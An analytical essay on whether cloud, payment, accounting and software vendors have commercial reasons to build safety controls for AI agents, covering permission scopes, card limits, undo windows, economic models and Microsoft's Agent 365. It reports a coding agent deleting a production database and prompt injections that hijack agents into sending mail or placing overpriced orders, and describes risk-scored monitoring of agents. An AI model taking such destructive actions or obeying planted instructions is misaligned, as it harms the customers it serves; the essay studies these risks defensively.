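# Whether infrastructure vendors have market incentives to build safety controls for AI agents

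## How agents get access, and how the vendors make money

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It reads files, calls other software, fills in forms and spends money, and it does nearly all of this inside systems that other companies run. Those companies are the infrastructure vendors, or vendors for short. They sell the cloud servers, payment services, bank accounts and business software that agents use. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though some vendors supply their own. The customer is the person or firm that pays the vendor and uses the agent.

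A vendor can offer an agent scoped access, meaning permission that the customer can withdraw and that covers only specified actions, data, amounts or times. It can also offer broad access, which lets the agent do most of what the customer's own account can do, or it can keep agents out. Agent safety controls are features that limit, record, check or reverse what an agent does, and they cost money to build. Whether vendors have a commercial reason to build them depends on what a control does in practice and on how the vendor charges.

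### One invoice, four vendors

A small firm might use an agent to handle its bills. The agent runs on a rented cloud server, reads invoices in the firm's mailbox, enters them in the accounting system and pays the suppliers.

The crude method is to give the agent the owner's passwords, which works at once and requires no vendor to build anything. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, lists the drawbacks. The software gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The owner can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes everything behind that password. With the owner's passwords, the invoice agent could empty the mailbox, rewrite the accounts and drain the bank balance, and every record would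 show the owner doing it.

The usual alternative is OAuth, which gives outside software limited access to a service (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The customer signs in on the vendor's own page and approves the list of permissions the agent provider has requested. The vendor then issues an access token, which lets the software act without the customer's password. The software attaches the token to each request, and the vendor refuses any request outside the token's permissions, or scopes. The customer can later revoke that token without affecting the others.

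Vendors decide how narrow the scopes are. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) says that software "must not" obtain tokens by collecting the user's password, but it says only that tokens "should" carry the minimum privilege for the job. A vendor whose tokens give full access is therefore going against a recommendation, not breaking an absolute rule.

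Gmail offers several access scopes. One allows only reading, another allows reading, writing and sending but not permanent deletion, and the widest allows everything, including deletion that skips the trash. The invoice agent needs only the first. A read-only token prevents it from sending or deleting mail, even if a hostile sender hides instructions in an email for the agent to follow (a prompt injection). The token still lets the agent read the whole archive, because no Gmail scope limits a standing agent to mail from suppliers.

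Most of the work of getting access falls on the agent provider. Google classes both the read-only and the full-mailbox scope as restricted, so asking only to read mail does not put a provider in a lighter class of review. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires a provider whose servers handle such data to pass a yearly assessment by an outside assessor, and approval can take several weeks. Google tells developers that users grant limited, clearly described scopes more readily, which would be a commercial reason to ask for little, but it gives no figures. Some developers evidently ask for broad access anyway. In a forum thread, *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, users of the automation tool n8n report that its ready-made Gmail connection also requests permission to modify and compose mail, and fails if the customer refuses. They got round this by configuring a custom credential,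 which few small firms will do.

Next the agent enters the bill in the accounts. Xero, an accounting-software company, used to bundle its permissions. One user complained on its feedback site, in *Create more granular accounting scopes*, that customers could not let software create sales invoices without also giving it access to all bank transactions. According to Xero's *Granular Scopes*, apps created since 2 March 2026 use narrower permissions, called scopes, and older apps have until September 2027 to switch. Every existing customer of an older app must consent again. Xero adds new scopes to those already granted, so a customer who clicks through the new consent page can end up with the old broad permission still in place alongside the new narrow one. *update your app to granular scopes*, from the sales and marketing software company HubSpot, describes a similar split starting on 8 September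 2026.

The controls are tightest where the agent pays. Mercury, a business-banking service, offers a card made for agents. Under the terms in Mercury's *Agent cards*, a person sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent cannot raise the limit, create more agent cards or unfreeze a card that a person has frozen, and the customer cannot switch these protections off. If the limit is $2,000 a month, a hijacked agent can spend at most $2,000 a month on the card. The payment processor Stripe offers more adjustable controls. According to its *Issuing for agents*, a business can restrict a card to certain kinds of merchant, issue a single-use card, or run its own check on every charge. If that check doesn't answer within two seconds, the card's standing rules decide. Stripe also offers a payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. According to Stripe's *shared payment tokens*, the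 token never reveals the card number. A Mercury agent does receive the card number, so the number's safety then depends on the system where the agent runs.

A spending limit won't stop a forged invoice for a plausible amount, and it will block a genuine bill that exceeds the limit. A person might catch the forgery. In Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, a person has to approve each request from an agent, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, but the company plans to let people set limits and choose when agents may act without asking. Fewer approvals would make agents more useful, since a firm that approves two hundred payments by hand saves little work.

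The clearest failure involved a cloud server. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine. Railway has four levels of access, and this token had the widest, which covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had a suitable narrower scope but did not make the choice clear, so "the path of least resistance" led customers to grant more access than the job needed, much like a default setting. A person who deleted a database in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours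 to undo it, but the same command through the programming interface took effect immediately.

Railway recovered the data and gave the programming interface the same 48-hour undo window. A narrower token might not have prevented the loss. *empty pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, objects that Railway's project token, the narrowest the article describes, allowed any action within one environment. A token created for a minor chore in production could still have deleted the production database. The undo window would have saved the database with either token, at almost no inconvenience to the customer.

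Vendors also keep an audit log, a record of which agent did what, when and under whose authority. The log adds almost no friction, but by itself it prevents nothing. If an agent shares its owner's password, the log shows only the owner, whereas access tokens let the vendor tell the agent's requests from the owner's. Stripe also lets a business label a card with an agent's identifier, so that each charge can be traced to that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an access token belongs to one service and cannot link an agent's activity across several. If the firm pays a fraudster, someone has to match the email, the ledger entry and the card charge across separate logs.

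### What the vendors charge for

Cloud companies bill mainly for usage, meaning computing time, storage and data transfer. An agent that builds and runs software all day brings in a lot of revenue, and Abdelwahab reports that many of Railway's users now arrive through one. A consent screen that stops a deployment costs the vendor sales. So does a cap that halts an agent stuck in a loop, because the vendor bills for the wasted computing too. But a lost database can make a customer leave, which loses the vendor years of revenue. Usage billing therefore gives cloud vendors the most reason to grant agents wide permissions and make their mistakes reversible. Consistent with this, Railway changed the undo window within the week but only promised to take another look at the confusing choice of tokens.

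Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and processors such as Stripe, take a fee on each payment, so they lose the fee on any purchase that a spending limit blocks. But limits also bring in fees from customers who would not dare give an agent a card without them. It is hard to say how many such customers there are. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said people were already giving the company's ordinary virtual cards to agents. So the demand for agent payments was real, and some customers did not need a card designed for agents. However, Mercury's ordinary virtual cards also have spending limits, so these customers still had some controls. Disputed payments make the net effect on revenue harder to work out, because their cost to each company depends on who has to bear the loss.

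Business software vendors use different pricing models. Many charge by the seat, a fee for each person with a login. An agent that does the work of four clerks could eliminate several of those fees, which gives the vendor a reason to charge separately for agents, sell its own, or make other companies' agents harder to use. A vendor that sells in tiers can reserve the better controls for a more expensive plan, which earns money from them but leaves customers on the cheap plan without them.

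Xero also charges the makers of connected software. Under Xero's *App Plans and Fees*, a provider pays nothing for up to five connections, 35 Australian dollars a month for up to 50, and 1,445 dollars for up to 10,000, or about 14 cents a connection at full use. Sending data into Xero is free. On the paid plans with a listed price, taking data out costs 2.40 dollars a gigabyte above a monthly allowance. This gives an agent provider a reason to fetch less data, and a narrow scope helps it do so. But the charge depends on volume, so copying a payroll file of a few kilobytes costs almost nothing.

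Xero restricts access to some of its most sensitive data with more than usage fees. Software that serves many businesses can read the ledger journals only on the 1,445-dollar plan or above, and only after passing a security assessment every year, according to Xero's *Pricing and Policy Updates*. This rule serves both safety and revenue, and an outsider cannot tell which motive produced it. Xero's stated reasons for the fees are a cheap entry point and predictable costs for developers, according to Accounting Today's *Xero shifts to tiered pricing model for developers*. Xero began moving to the new fees and to narrower scopes on the same day, 2 March 2026.

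Nick Houldsworth, who led Xero's strategy for outside apps from 2017 to 2022, preferred the older arrangement, in which Xero took a share of a partner's revenue only when Xero had delivered the customer. He says in Public Accountant's *Your Xero app stack is about to get pricier* that this "aligned incentives" and that charging for access is double-dipping. Houldsworth co-founded a company whose product connects to Xero, so he has a stake in the matter. But his distinction holds, because a revenue share pays the vendor when connected software wins customers, while an access fee pays it whether or not the connection is useful.

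Banks earn money on deposits by lending them out at a higher rate than they pay depositors, and on cards by taking a fee from each purchase. Card income grows when agents shop, but an agent would reduce deposit income if it moved idle cash every night to whichever account paid the most interest. A bank could therefore rationally issue cards for agents while refusing to give outside agents access to its accounts. It could cite security as the reason for refusing, and that concern may be sincere.

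### The case for market provision, and the case against

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argues that private companies will build most of the systems that agents need. He reasons that people are more likely to use agents they can control, so companies will want to build limited and revocable permissions, action previews, undo functions and monitoring. Websites want to block spam and scrapers without turning away agents that come to buy, so they will want tools that can tell them apart.

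Chan expects market incentives to do less to reduce systemic risk. If several firms use the same agent to manage their inventory, an attacker could hijack the agents at all of them by hiding one instruction on a supplier's website. Hardly anyone considers how much an agent adds to that danger when choosing one. The danger is an externality, an effect of a deal on someone outside it. Finance offers a discouraging precedent, because US regulators standardised the circuit breakers that halt trading in a plunge only after the crash of 1987.

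Chan has reservations even where he thinks incentives are strong. A company might set the default spending limit too high, or hide the undo function for certain actions. It might also underinvest in security, which costs a lot, brings no immediate return and can make a product harder to use. But he notes that private companies championed encrypted web connections, and that demand for security rises after public failures. He also worries that a vendor could give higher rate limits to agents it favours, or lock customers in by making its systems incompatible with rival systems. He recommends that governments watch all of these issues and, for now, do little more.

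Chan says that the incentive to help users control agents falls particularly on the companies that develop agents. But most of the controls in the invoice task belong to the vendors that provide the mailbox, accounting system, card and cloud hosting. A customer can change agents in an afternoon, but few firms would move their accounts to another system just to get narrower permission scopes. If customers don't leave over a missing control, their wish for it puts little pressure on the vendor. In their joint paper, Chan and colleagues are less confident, saying it is unclear whether the market will provide tools for overseeing agents to a socially optimal degree. They point to social media companies, which have not given users fine control over their feeds, perhaps because less sensational feeds would bring in less advertising.

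The opposing hypothesis is that vendors will underinvest in controls or block agents outright. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) observes that broad access makes an agent more useful, so a company that competes on usefulness has a reason to ask for more access. Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to data and tools, which came out in November 2024 with no authorization framework. Later versions added one but left it optional. The paper also cites the first iPhone and Android interfaces, which left user data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google tightened them only after several years, some scandals and intervention by the US Federal Trade Commission. The smartphone example is the stronger of the two, because a vendor can still require authorization when the standard leaves it optional. Railway's own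 MCP service, for instance, makes customers choose which projects an agent can reach and issues short-lived tokens.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) explains why a platform might restrict agents that customers bring with them and favour agents it supplies itself. Admitting a customer's own agent saves the platform computing and reduces its liability, but the platform loses information about how people use the service, chances to steer them towards profitable options, and some of its hold on them. It might therefore slow outside agents down or require everyone to use its own. Some restriction would be reasonable in any case, because agents can create traffic that a website's owner has to pay for. The paper cites a feature from the network company Cloudflare that lets sites charge automated visitors, so that whoever causes the cost pays it.

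If customer demand is enough to make vendors build safety controls, they should release them before accidents happen, turn them on by default, and apply them to outside agents on the same terms as their own. Mercury's card comes close to that. Railway already had an undo window in its dashboard, but extended it to the interface that agents use only after an agent deleted a customer's database.

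## When a control pays for the vendor that builds it

A vendor that cares only about profit will build an agent safety control when

added revenue + the vendor's share of the avoided loss > building cost + business lost to friction

Added revenue means fees for the control and the margin on any customers it attracts. The avoided loss is all the damage the control prevents, whoever would have suffered it. The vendor's share is the part that would have cost the vendor money, through refunds, compensation or customers who leave after an incident. Friction from consent screens, refused requests or approval steps can drive customers away.

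A control is worth building overall if the total loss it avoids exceeds the costs on the right-hand side. The vendor counts only its own share of that avoided loss, so it can rationally decline to build a control that would save its customers far more than it costs. A fee could close the gap, because customers would pay only part of what they save.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor has 10,000 customers and earns a margin of $1,000 a year on each. A new control would cost $300,000 a year to build and maintain, and 2% of customers would leave because of the friction, which would reduce margin by $200,000 a year. The control would therefore cost the vendor $500,000 a year. For each customer who stays, it would cut the yearly risk of a serious agent incident from 1% to 0.4%. Each incident does $200,000 of damage.

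Among the 9,800 remaining customers, the control prevents about 59 incidents a year, which would have caused $11.76 million in losses. The vendor breaks even if it would otherwise have borne about 4% of those losses. If it would have borne none, it can still break even by charging each remaining customer about $51 a year. An informed customer would pay that, because the control prevents an average of $1,200 in losses per customer each year.

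If an incident does only $5,000 of damage, the same 59 incidents add up to $294,000, which is less than the building cost even before counting the lost customers. Each customer would save $30 but pay $51, so the control isn't worth building, however the parties divide the loss.

| Case | Avoided loss per year | Yearly cost to vendor | Share of loss at which vendor breaks even | Fee at which vendor breaks even | Average saving per customer |
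|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 incidents, 2% of customers leave | $11.76 million | $500,000 | 4.3% | $51 | $1,200 |
| $200,000 incidents, no friction | $12 million | $300,000 | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| $200,000 incidents, 2% leave, only 1,000 customers at the start | $1.18 million | $320,000 | 27% | $327 | $1,200 |
| $5,000 incidents, 2% of customers leave | $294,000 | $500,000 | None | $51 | $30 |

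Friction greatly affects whether a control pays for itself. Suppose every customer who suffers an incident leaves, and would otherwise have stayed for five more years. The vendor then loses $5,000 of margin per incident, or 2.5% of the damage. Avoiding that loss just covers the cost of a control without friction, but not of one that drives away 2% of customers. Railway quickly fixed its undo window, which is nearly frictionless, but responded more slowly on narrower tokens, which can make a deployment fail. This fits the estimate, but one company's behaviour in one week is weak evidence.

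A control costs about as much to build for 1,000 customers as for 10,000, so the smaller vendor breaks even only if it would otherwise bear a far larger share of each customer's losses or can charge a far higher fee. Small vendors might therefore leave out controls that large ones offer, even if their customers face the same risk.

### Why the revenue may not appear

A vendor may struggle to sell even $1,200 of protection for $51, because it can charge its customers only for the part of the avoided loss that they expect to bear. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed poor security on perverse incentives at least as much as on technical difficulty. He expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system was not the one that suffered when it failed. Banks that could blame their customers for cash-machine fraud, for example, grew careless.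 People also pay little to protect others. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their machine, but hardly $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon.

Competition can make this worse. Software platforms become more valuable as more people use them, cost a lot to create but little to copy, and are hard to leave. One firm therefore tends to dominate the market, so an early lead can be worth more than a sound product. Anderson considered it "perfectly rational" to ship early and get the product right by the third version. Platform vendors also have to attract developers, and mandatory security makes developers' work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but Anderson notes that most applications ran with administrator privileges, which often made the controls irrelevant.

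Agent providers are now in the position those developers were in. If narrow permissions break a popular agent, the vendor may lose many more than 2% of its customers, because each agent that drops the platform makes it less useful to everyone else. Once customers are locked in, the friction from a control drives fewer of them away, so the vendor loses less by adding one. But they also stay after incidents, so the vendor gains less from preventing incidents. Lock-in could therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to add controls. Xero and HubSpot narrowed their permissions only after their platforms were well established, which fits Anderson's account.

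Security features can also earn money for reasons that have little to do with safety, so the added revenue in the inequality can be large even for a control that does little to improve it. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who explained in 1849 why some railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs were cheap, but leaving them off pushed passengers who could afford second class to pay for it. A vendor could leave a cheap control out of its basic plan for the same reason. Anderson also describes Microsoft's Passport, a single login for many websites, as mainly an attempt to gain control of the markets for web servers and shopping data.

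Customers also need to know what they are buying. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can ruin a market. In Anderson's illustration of the argument, 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers first offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

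The same thing could happen with agent safety controls. Suppose two vendors advertise a filter that catches hijacked agents, but only one has paid to make it work. If customers can't tell the filters apart, both vendors can charge $51, so the working filter brings in no more revenue, and the vendor with the useless one keeps the money it saved.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a theoretical paper published by the Bank of Canada, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, clients cannot observe how much a firm invests in security. Firms can try to signal their investment to attract clients, but they still invest too little. A regulator can correct this by requiring a minimum investment or by shifting losses from clients to firms.

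This problem mostly doesn't affect controls that customers can test. A customer can check a $2,000 card limit by trying to spend $2,001, or check an undo window by deleting a spare database and trying to restore it. It is much harder to check how well a vendor guards its access tokens, whether its audit log has gaps, or whether its filter will catch a new kind of attack. Customer demand should therefore give vendors more reason to offer spending limits and undo windows than to improve the engineering behind them.

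Certification could help buyers judge quality they can't see for themselves, but Anderson distrusted schemes in which the vendor pays the evaluator. Under the Orange Book, an older US standard, the government evaluated products for its own use. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial evaluators, so they had a reason to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the process unsatisfactory in every one.

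### How much protection, and from whom

The worked example offered one control at one price, but a vendor can usually choose how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend if it bears the whole loss. They multiply the probability of an attack by the damage a successful one would do, which gives the potential loss, L. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. After the firm spends z dollars, it succeeds with the lower probability S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

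[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm keeps spending until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. Each dollar prevents less loss than the one before, so the firm stops while some risk remains. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. If the potential loss is small enough, the firm should spend nothing.

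In one simple version, S = v/(αz + 1), where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without added security, S is the chance after spending z dollars, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001, the potential loss is $400,000 and every attack would breach the unprotected system, the best amount to spend is $100,000. A vendor that bears half the loss would spend about $41,000, and one that bears a quarter would spend nothing. A vendor with a modest share of the loss may therefore have no incentive to spend anything.

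The 37% ceiling assumes that a firm already has some security and can add to it without fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb also leave out catastrophic losses, and with other forms of S the best amount to spend can approach the whole expected loss. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, nonetheless apply the ceiling to agents, advising organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on review, logging and automatic cut-offs. That limit is too strict because a new approval system has fixed costs.

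Darapaneni and colleagues are more persuasive on measurement. An organisation can't estimate the harm its agents might do without a record of what they did, so it needs an audit log to judge what its other controls are worth. They also say that nobody has estimated the harm from an agent action that no person reviews. A vendor applying the inequality today would have to guess the avoided loss.

Their simple model of human approval helps to explain friction. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β the rate at which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

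c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If the harm exceeds the cost of review, a person should review every action. If the harm is 30% of the review cost and β is 1.5, the cheapest policy is to review about 22% of actions. A firm with 200 routine payments would check 44 of them. A vendor that lets customers set the level of review can avoid much of the friction of requiring approval for every action.

Fewer reviews can also let errors repeat. In an example from the same book, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. The agent reads a planted instruction on a supplier's page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. A monthly limit like the one on Mercury's card would have capped the total, which the per-order limit did not do.

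Friction from human review may grow. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that automation keeps getting cheaper while checking its work still takes scarce human time. They expect firms to find it profitable to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified, leaving much of the risk to others. If they are right, customers may become less willing to pay for controls that slow agents down, even as the potential harm increases. Their argument is theoretical, and some controls, such as undo windows, need little human time.

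Customers can also protect themselves, for example by reading every bill before the agent pays it, so the vendor and the customer each have a reason to leave the work to the other. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models parties that each weigh their benefit from a working system against their cost of effort. If reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free-rides.

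That party may not be the one that can provide protection at the lowest cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a unit of protection costs the customer $10 and the vendor $1, while an incident would cost the customer $195,000 and the vendor $5,000. The customer's ratio of loss to protection cost is 19,500 and the vendor's is 5,000, so the customer provides all the protection, at ten times what the vendor would pay. The customer also buys less protection than the vendor would provide if it had to take both losses into account.

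Other protections are only as good as their weakest part. If several systems hold copies of an access token, a thief needs to break into only the worst-guarded one. Varian shows that the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the level of protection for everyone, because nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party. If costs differ between parties, reliability falls as more of them join. But a tight spending limit on the card holds even if the mailbox and the cloud server have both failed, so one careful vendor can be enough.

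The best liability rule depends on which of these situations applies. Where efforts add up, Varian would make the party that can prevent failures most cheaply pay for the others' losses. For many agent controls, that party would be the vendor. This rule doesn't work in general for weakest-link problems, because every party has to take care. For those, Varian would have a court set a standard of care and make whoever falls short of it pay.

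### Bargaining over the benefit

Even a vendor that bears none of the loss could profit from safety by charging more for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much of the benefit it would collect. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. The travel agencies pay for such accidents in fines or lost reputation, and the model provider bears no direct loss. They make their decisions in this order:

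1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, measured by the amount of data.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit of output, including accidents, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

In this model, n is the provider's safety data, starting from a baseline of 1, and k is the firm's own. The parameter a is the cost with perfect training, b is the extra cost when training is imperfect, and β sets how quickly that extra cost falls as data accumulates. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own data, although it helps every firm at once.

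Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step. Each firm wants a total amount of safety training, K, which depends on how strongly its costs affect its profit (A) and on the price of its data (λ):

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

It buys only what the provider has not already supplied:

k = max(0, K − n^ρ)

A firm therefore cuts its own spending when the provider spends more, but the total never falls.

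The provider anticipates this. While the firms still add data of their own, the provider's data mainly saves them money, and the provider chooses

n = (m × g × ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

where m is the number of firms, λₚ is the price of the provider's data and g is the fraction of the firms' gain that the provider collects in fees. If the provider trains the model so thoroughly that the firms add nothing, its data reduces accidents instead, and it chooses

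n = (m × g × ρβbA/λₚ)^(1/(1 + ρβ))

The provider picks the smaller of these two amounts, but never less than the baseline. Investment rises with the number of firms, much as a control was easier to justify with 10,000 customers than with 1,000.

The provider pays for all of its data but collects only the fraction g of the benefit. It has already spent the money by the time it bargains, so each firm can hold out for part of the gain. The firms together would sometimes be willing to pay for more safety training than they get by bargaining over fees separately.

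Suppose the provider collects half the gain and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still add data, the provider invests only a quarter of the amount that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The firms make up the difference, so the final product is as safe as before but costs more. This resembles Varian's result, in which the wrong party can end up doing the work. If the firms add nothing of their own, the provider's underinvestment can make the product less safe.

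Competition, by contrast, encourages firms to spend on safety, because a firm that cuts its accident costs can take business from its rivals. Firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. However, competition also shrinks profits, which can reduce investment overall.

The type of fee also affects how much profit a firm loses. A token fee charges for each unit of text the AI model processes (these tokens are unrelated to access tokens). It makes each extra sale more expensive, so the firm sells less and becomes less competitive. In Tsoy's model, with five firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), each dollar of token fees above the provider's running costs reduces a firm's profit by about $1.41. A subscription in the same model covers the running costs plus a fixed sum, and each dollar of that sum reduces profit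 by only a dollar.

The provider can therefore collect more of the benefit through a subscription than through a token fee, so it invests more in safety. In the example above, a token fee would cut its investment from a quarter of the best joint amount to about an eighth. By analogy, a cloud company that bills for usage would gain less from safety than a software vendor that charges a flat fee.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing cost from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to recover it, and neither profits nor safety investment change. Liability on top of the existing costs can raise investment if training prevents the accidents in question. If it doesn't, the liability mostly makes the model less profitable, which gives the provider less reason to invest.

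In the Bank of Canada model, by contrast, moving losses to firms does raise investment. The models differ in what customers can see. Tsoy's result on liability assumes that the provider and each firm know the risks and bargain over the fee and the firm's safety training together, while clients in the Bank of Canada model cannot see what they are getting. A large retailer that negotiates its own cloud contract is closer to Tsoy's assumption. The small firm with the invoice agent accepts standard terms and probably doesn't know the risks, so making its vendors liable is more likely to change what they build.

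Tsoy models training data for safety, not access controls. The main difference is that access controls can add friction. In the model, more safety data never makes the AI less useful, but a narrow scope or a spending limit can stop an agent from doing its job. Including this friction would probably lower the investment the model predicts. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one drive the others out of business. The model covers lower-impact errors that decline smoothly with more data and excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether a vendor would pay to stop one hidden instruction from hijacking all its customers' agents at once.

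## Selling safety controls as a product

A vendor can sell a safety control for agents as a separate product or include it only in an expensive plan. It can also charge little or nothing for the control and make money from the computing the agents use, because large customers won't deploy agents without the control. Any of these approaches can pay for the engineering, but each leaves different customers unprotected.

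### Microsoft Agent 365 and the E7 tier

Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's AI agents, including those made by other companies. Microsoft began selling it on 1 May 2026, together with a new top tier of its office software called Microsoft 365 E7, according to the company's blog post *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (carolinestanford, 2026). Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month and E7 costs $99. E7 includes Agent 365, the Copilot AI assistant, a set of identity and network controls called Entra Suite, and everything in E5, the previous top tier. The prices appear to have held. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's questions and answers from August, still lists $15, and Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), a guide for small organisations, listed $99 for E7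 in late October.

Microsoft earns more from selling the E7 bundle than from selling Agent 365, its control product for agents, alone. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, lists the separate prices per user as $60 for E5, $30 for Copilot, $12 for Entra Suite and $15 for Agent 365, a total of $117. A company that has E5 and adds only Agent 365 pays $75 a user. For another $24, it can move to E7 and get Copilot and Entra Suite, which would cost $42 separately. The discount gives a company whose security team wants to control agents a reason to buy Copilot, an AI assistant, as well.

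Some Agent 365 features are free. According to Microsoft's licensing FAQ, every cloud subscriber can give agents an identity, list them, see basic usage figures, and block or delete them. Subscribers need a licence to limit which tools an agent can use, set access rules that respond to risk, protect against data leaks, and detect and block threats. So a small firm can switch off its invoice agent for free, but it has to pay for most of the features that would let the agent keep working within limits. Ordinary permission scopes apply with or without a licence.

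The $15 price also understates the cost for many customers, because Microsoft sells Agent 365 only to those who already have certain other products. An enterprise user needs E5 or two separate security suites. The FAQ gives the example of a company with 5,000 users on the cheaper E3 plan with Copilot, 1,000 users on E5, and 2,500 frontline workers who have the security suites. The company can buy Agent 365 for the last two groups but not for the 5,000 E3 users, who all have an AI assistant. A small business formally needs only the Business Premium plan, but Microsoft says it must also buy two more suites "to unlock Agent 365 functionality". Microsoft says Agent 365 depends on security features in those products. That is a real technical constraint, but Microsoft also decided which plans would include the features.

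In an online question session that Emily_Perina (2026) posted, Microsoft's Casandra Marrero told a customer that autonomous agents keep working without an Agent 365 licence, but the customer can no longer see their usage data. A customer who doesn't pay therefore loses protection but can still run agents. The licence terms also discourage cautious administrators from applying the paid controls to everyone, because an organisation may be breaking its contract if unlicensed users benefit from them. Microsoft concedes that customers have limited ways to see who uses which agent, so they may struggle to work out how many licences they need.

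Each Agent 365 licence covers one person, however many agents that person runs. Ten people with a thousand agents would pay $150 a month, while a thousand people sharing ten agents would pay $15,000. The price depends on headcount, which is a poor measure of how much harm the agents could do. Like other software licensed per user, Agent 365 also loses revenue if agents replace staff. Microsoft says it has no usage charges for Agent 365 "yet".

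Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). This shows that agents are spreading quickly, but it is weak evidence that customers will pay for safety, because the registry comes free with any Microsoft cloud subscription. A count of paid licences would be much better evidence.

Selling controls gives Microsoft a reason to support its rivals' agents, because a central management system becomes more useful with every outside agent a customer connects. Microsoft is giving agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others their own identities in its system, and expects to finish adding them in December. A vendor that sold only its own agents would have less reason to make others easy to manage. Microsoft may not support all agents equally, however, since it warns that some paid features vary with the type of agent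 and the platform it runs on.

### The October 2026 risk controls

Microsoft announced stricter controls for AI agents on 19 October 2026. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) places them in E7 and in Project Perception, Microsoft's agent-based security system. The idea is to treat an agent like an employee who might make a mistake or turn against the company.

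*Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent might first be restricted to read-only access. The system can then hold its more consequential actions until a person approves them, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the agent. Permissions last only as long as a task and never exceed those of the person the agent works for. The monitoring runs outside the agent's container, so a hijacked agent can't switch it off.

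This is close to what the invoice agent needs, which is access to the mailbox only while it reads the bills. But few small firms will get it soon. The controls require E7, or Agent 365 with a particular version of Microsoft's Defender security software, and Digital Matters expects most small nonprofits to go without them this year. The controls were also unfinished when Microsoft announced them. The risk score moved to preview in November, so Microsoft can still change it. Large customers can also face delays, for reasons unrelated to their size. *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* (Foley, 2026) reports that the US government's version of E7 went on sale five months after the commercial one.

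The free tier has grown too, but mainly in monitoring. In November Microsoft made its agent usage figures available on more subscriptions without an Agent 365 licence, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026). The figures, which include active users, run time and error rate, could help a small firm notice a misbehaving agent but not restrain it.

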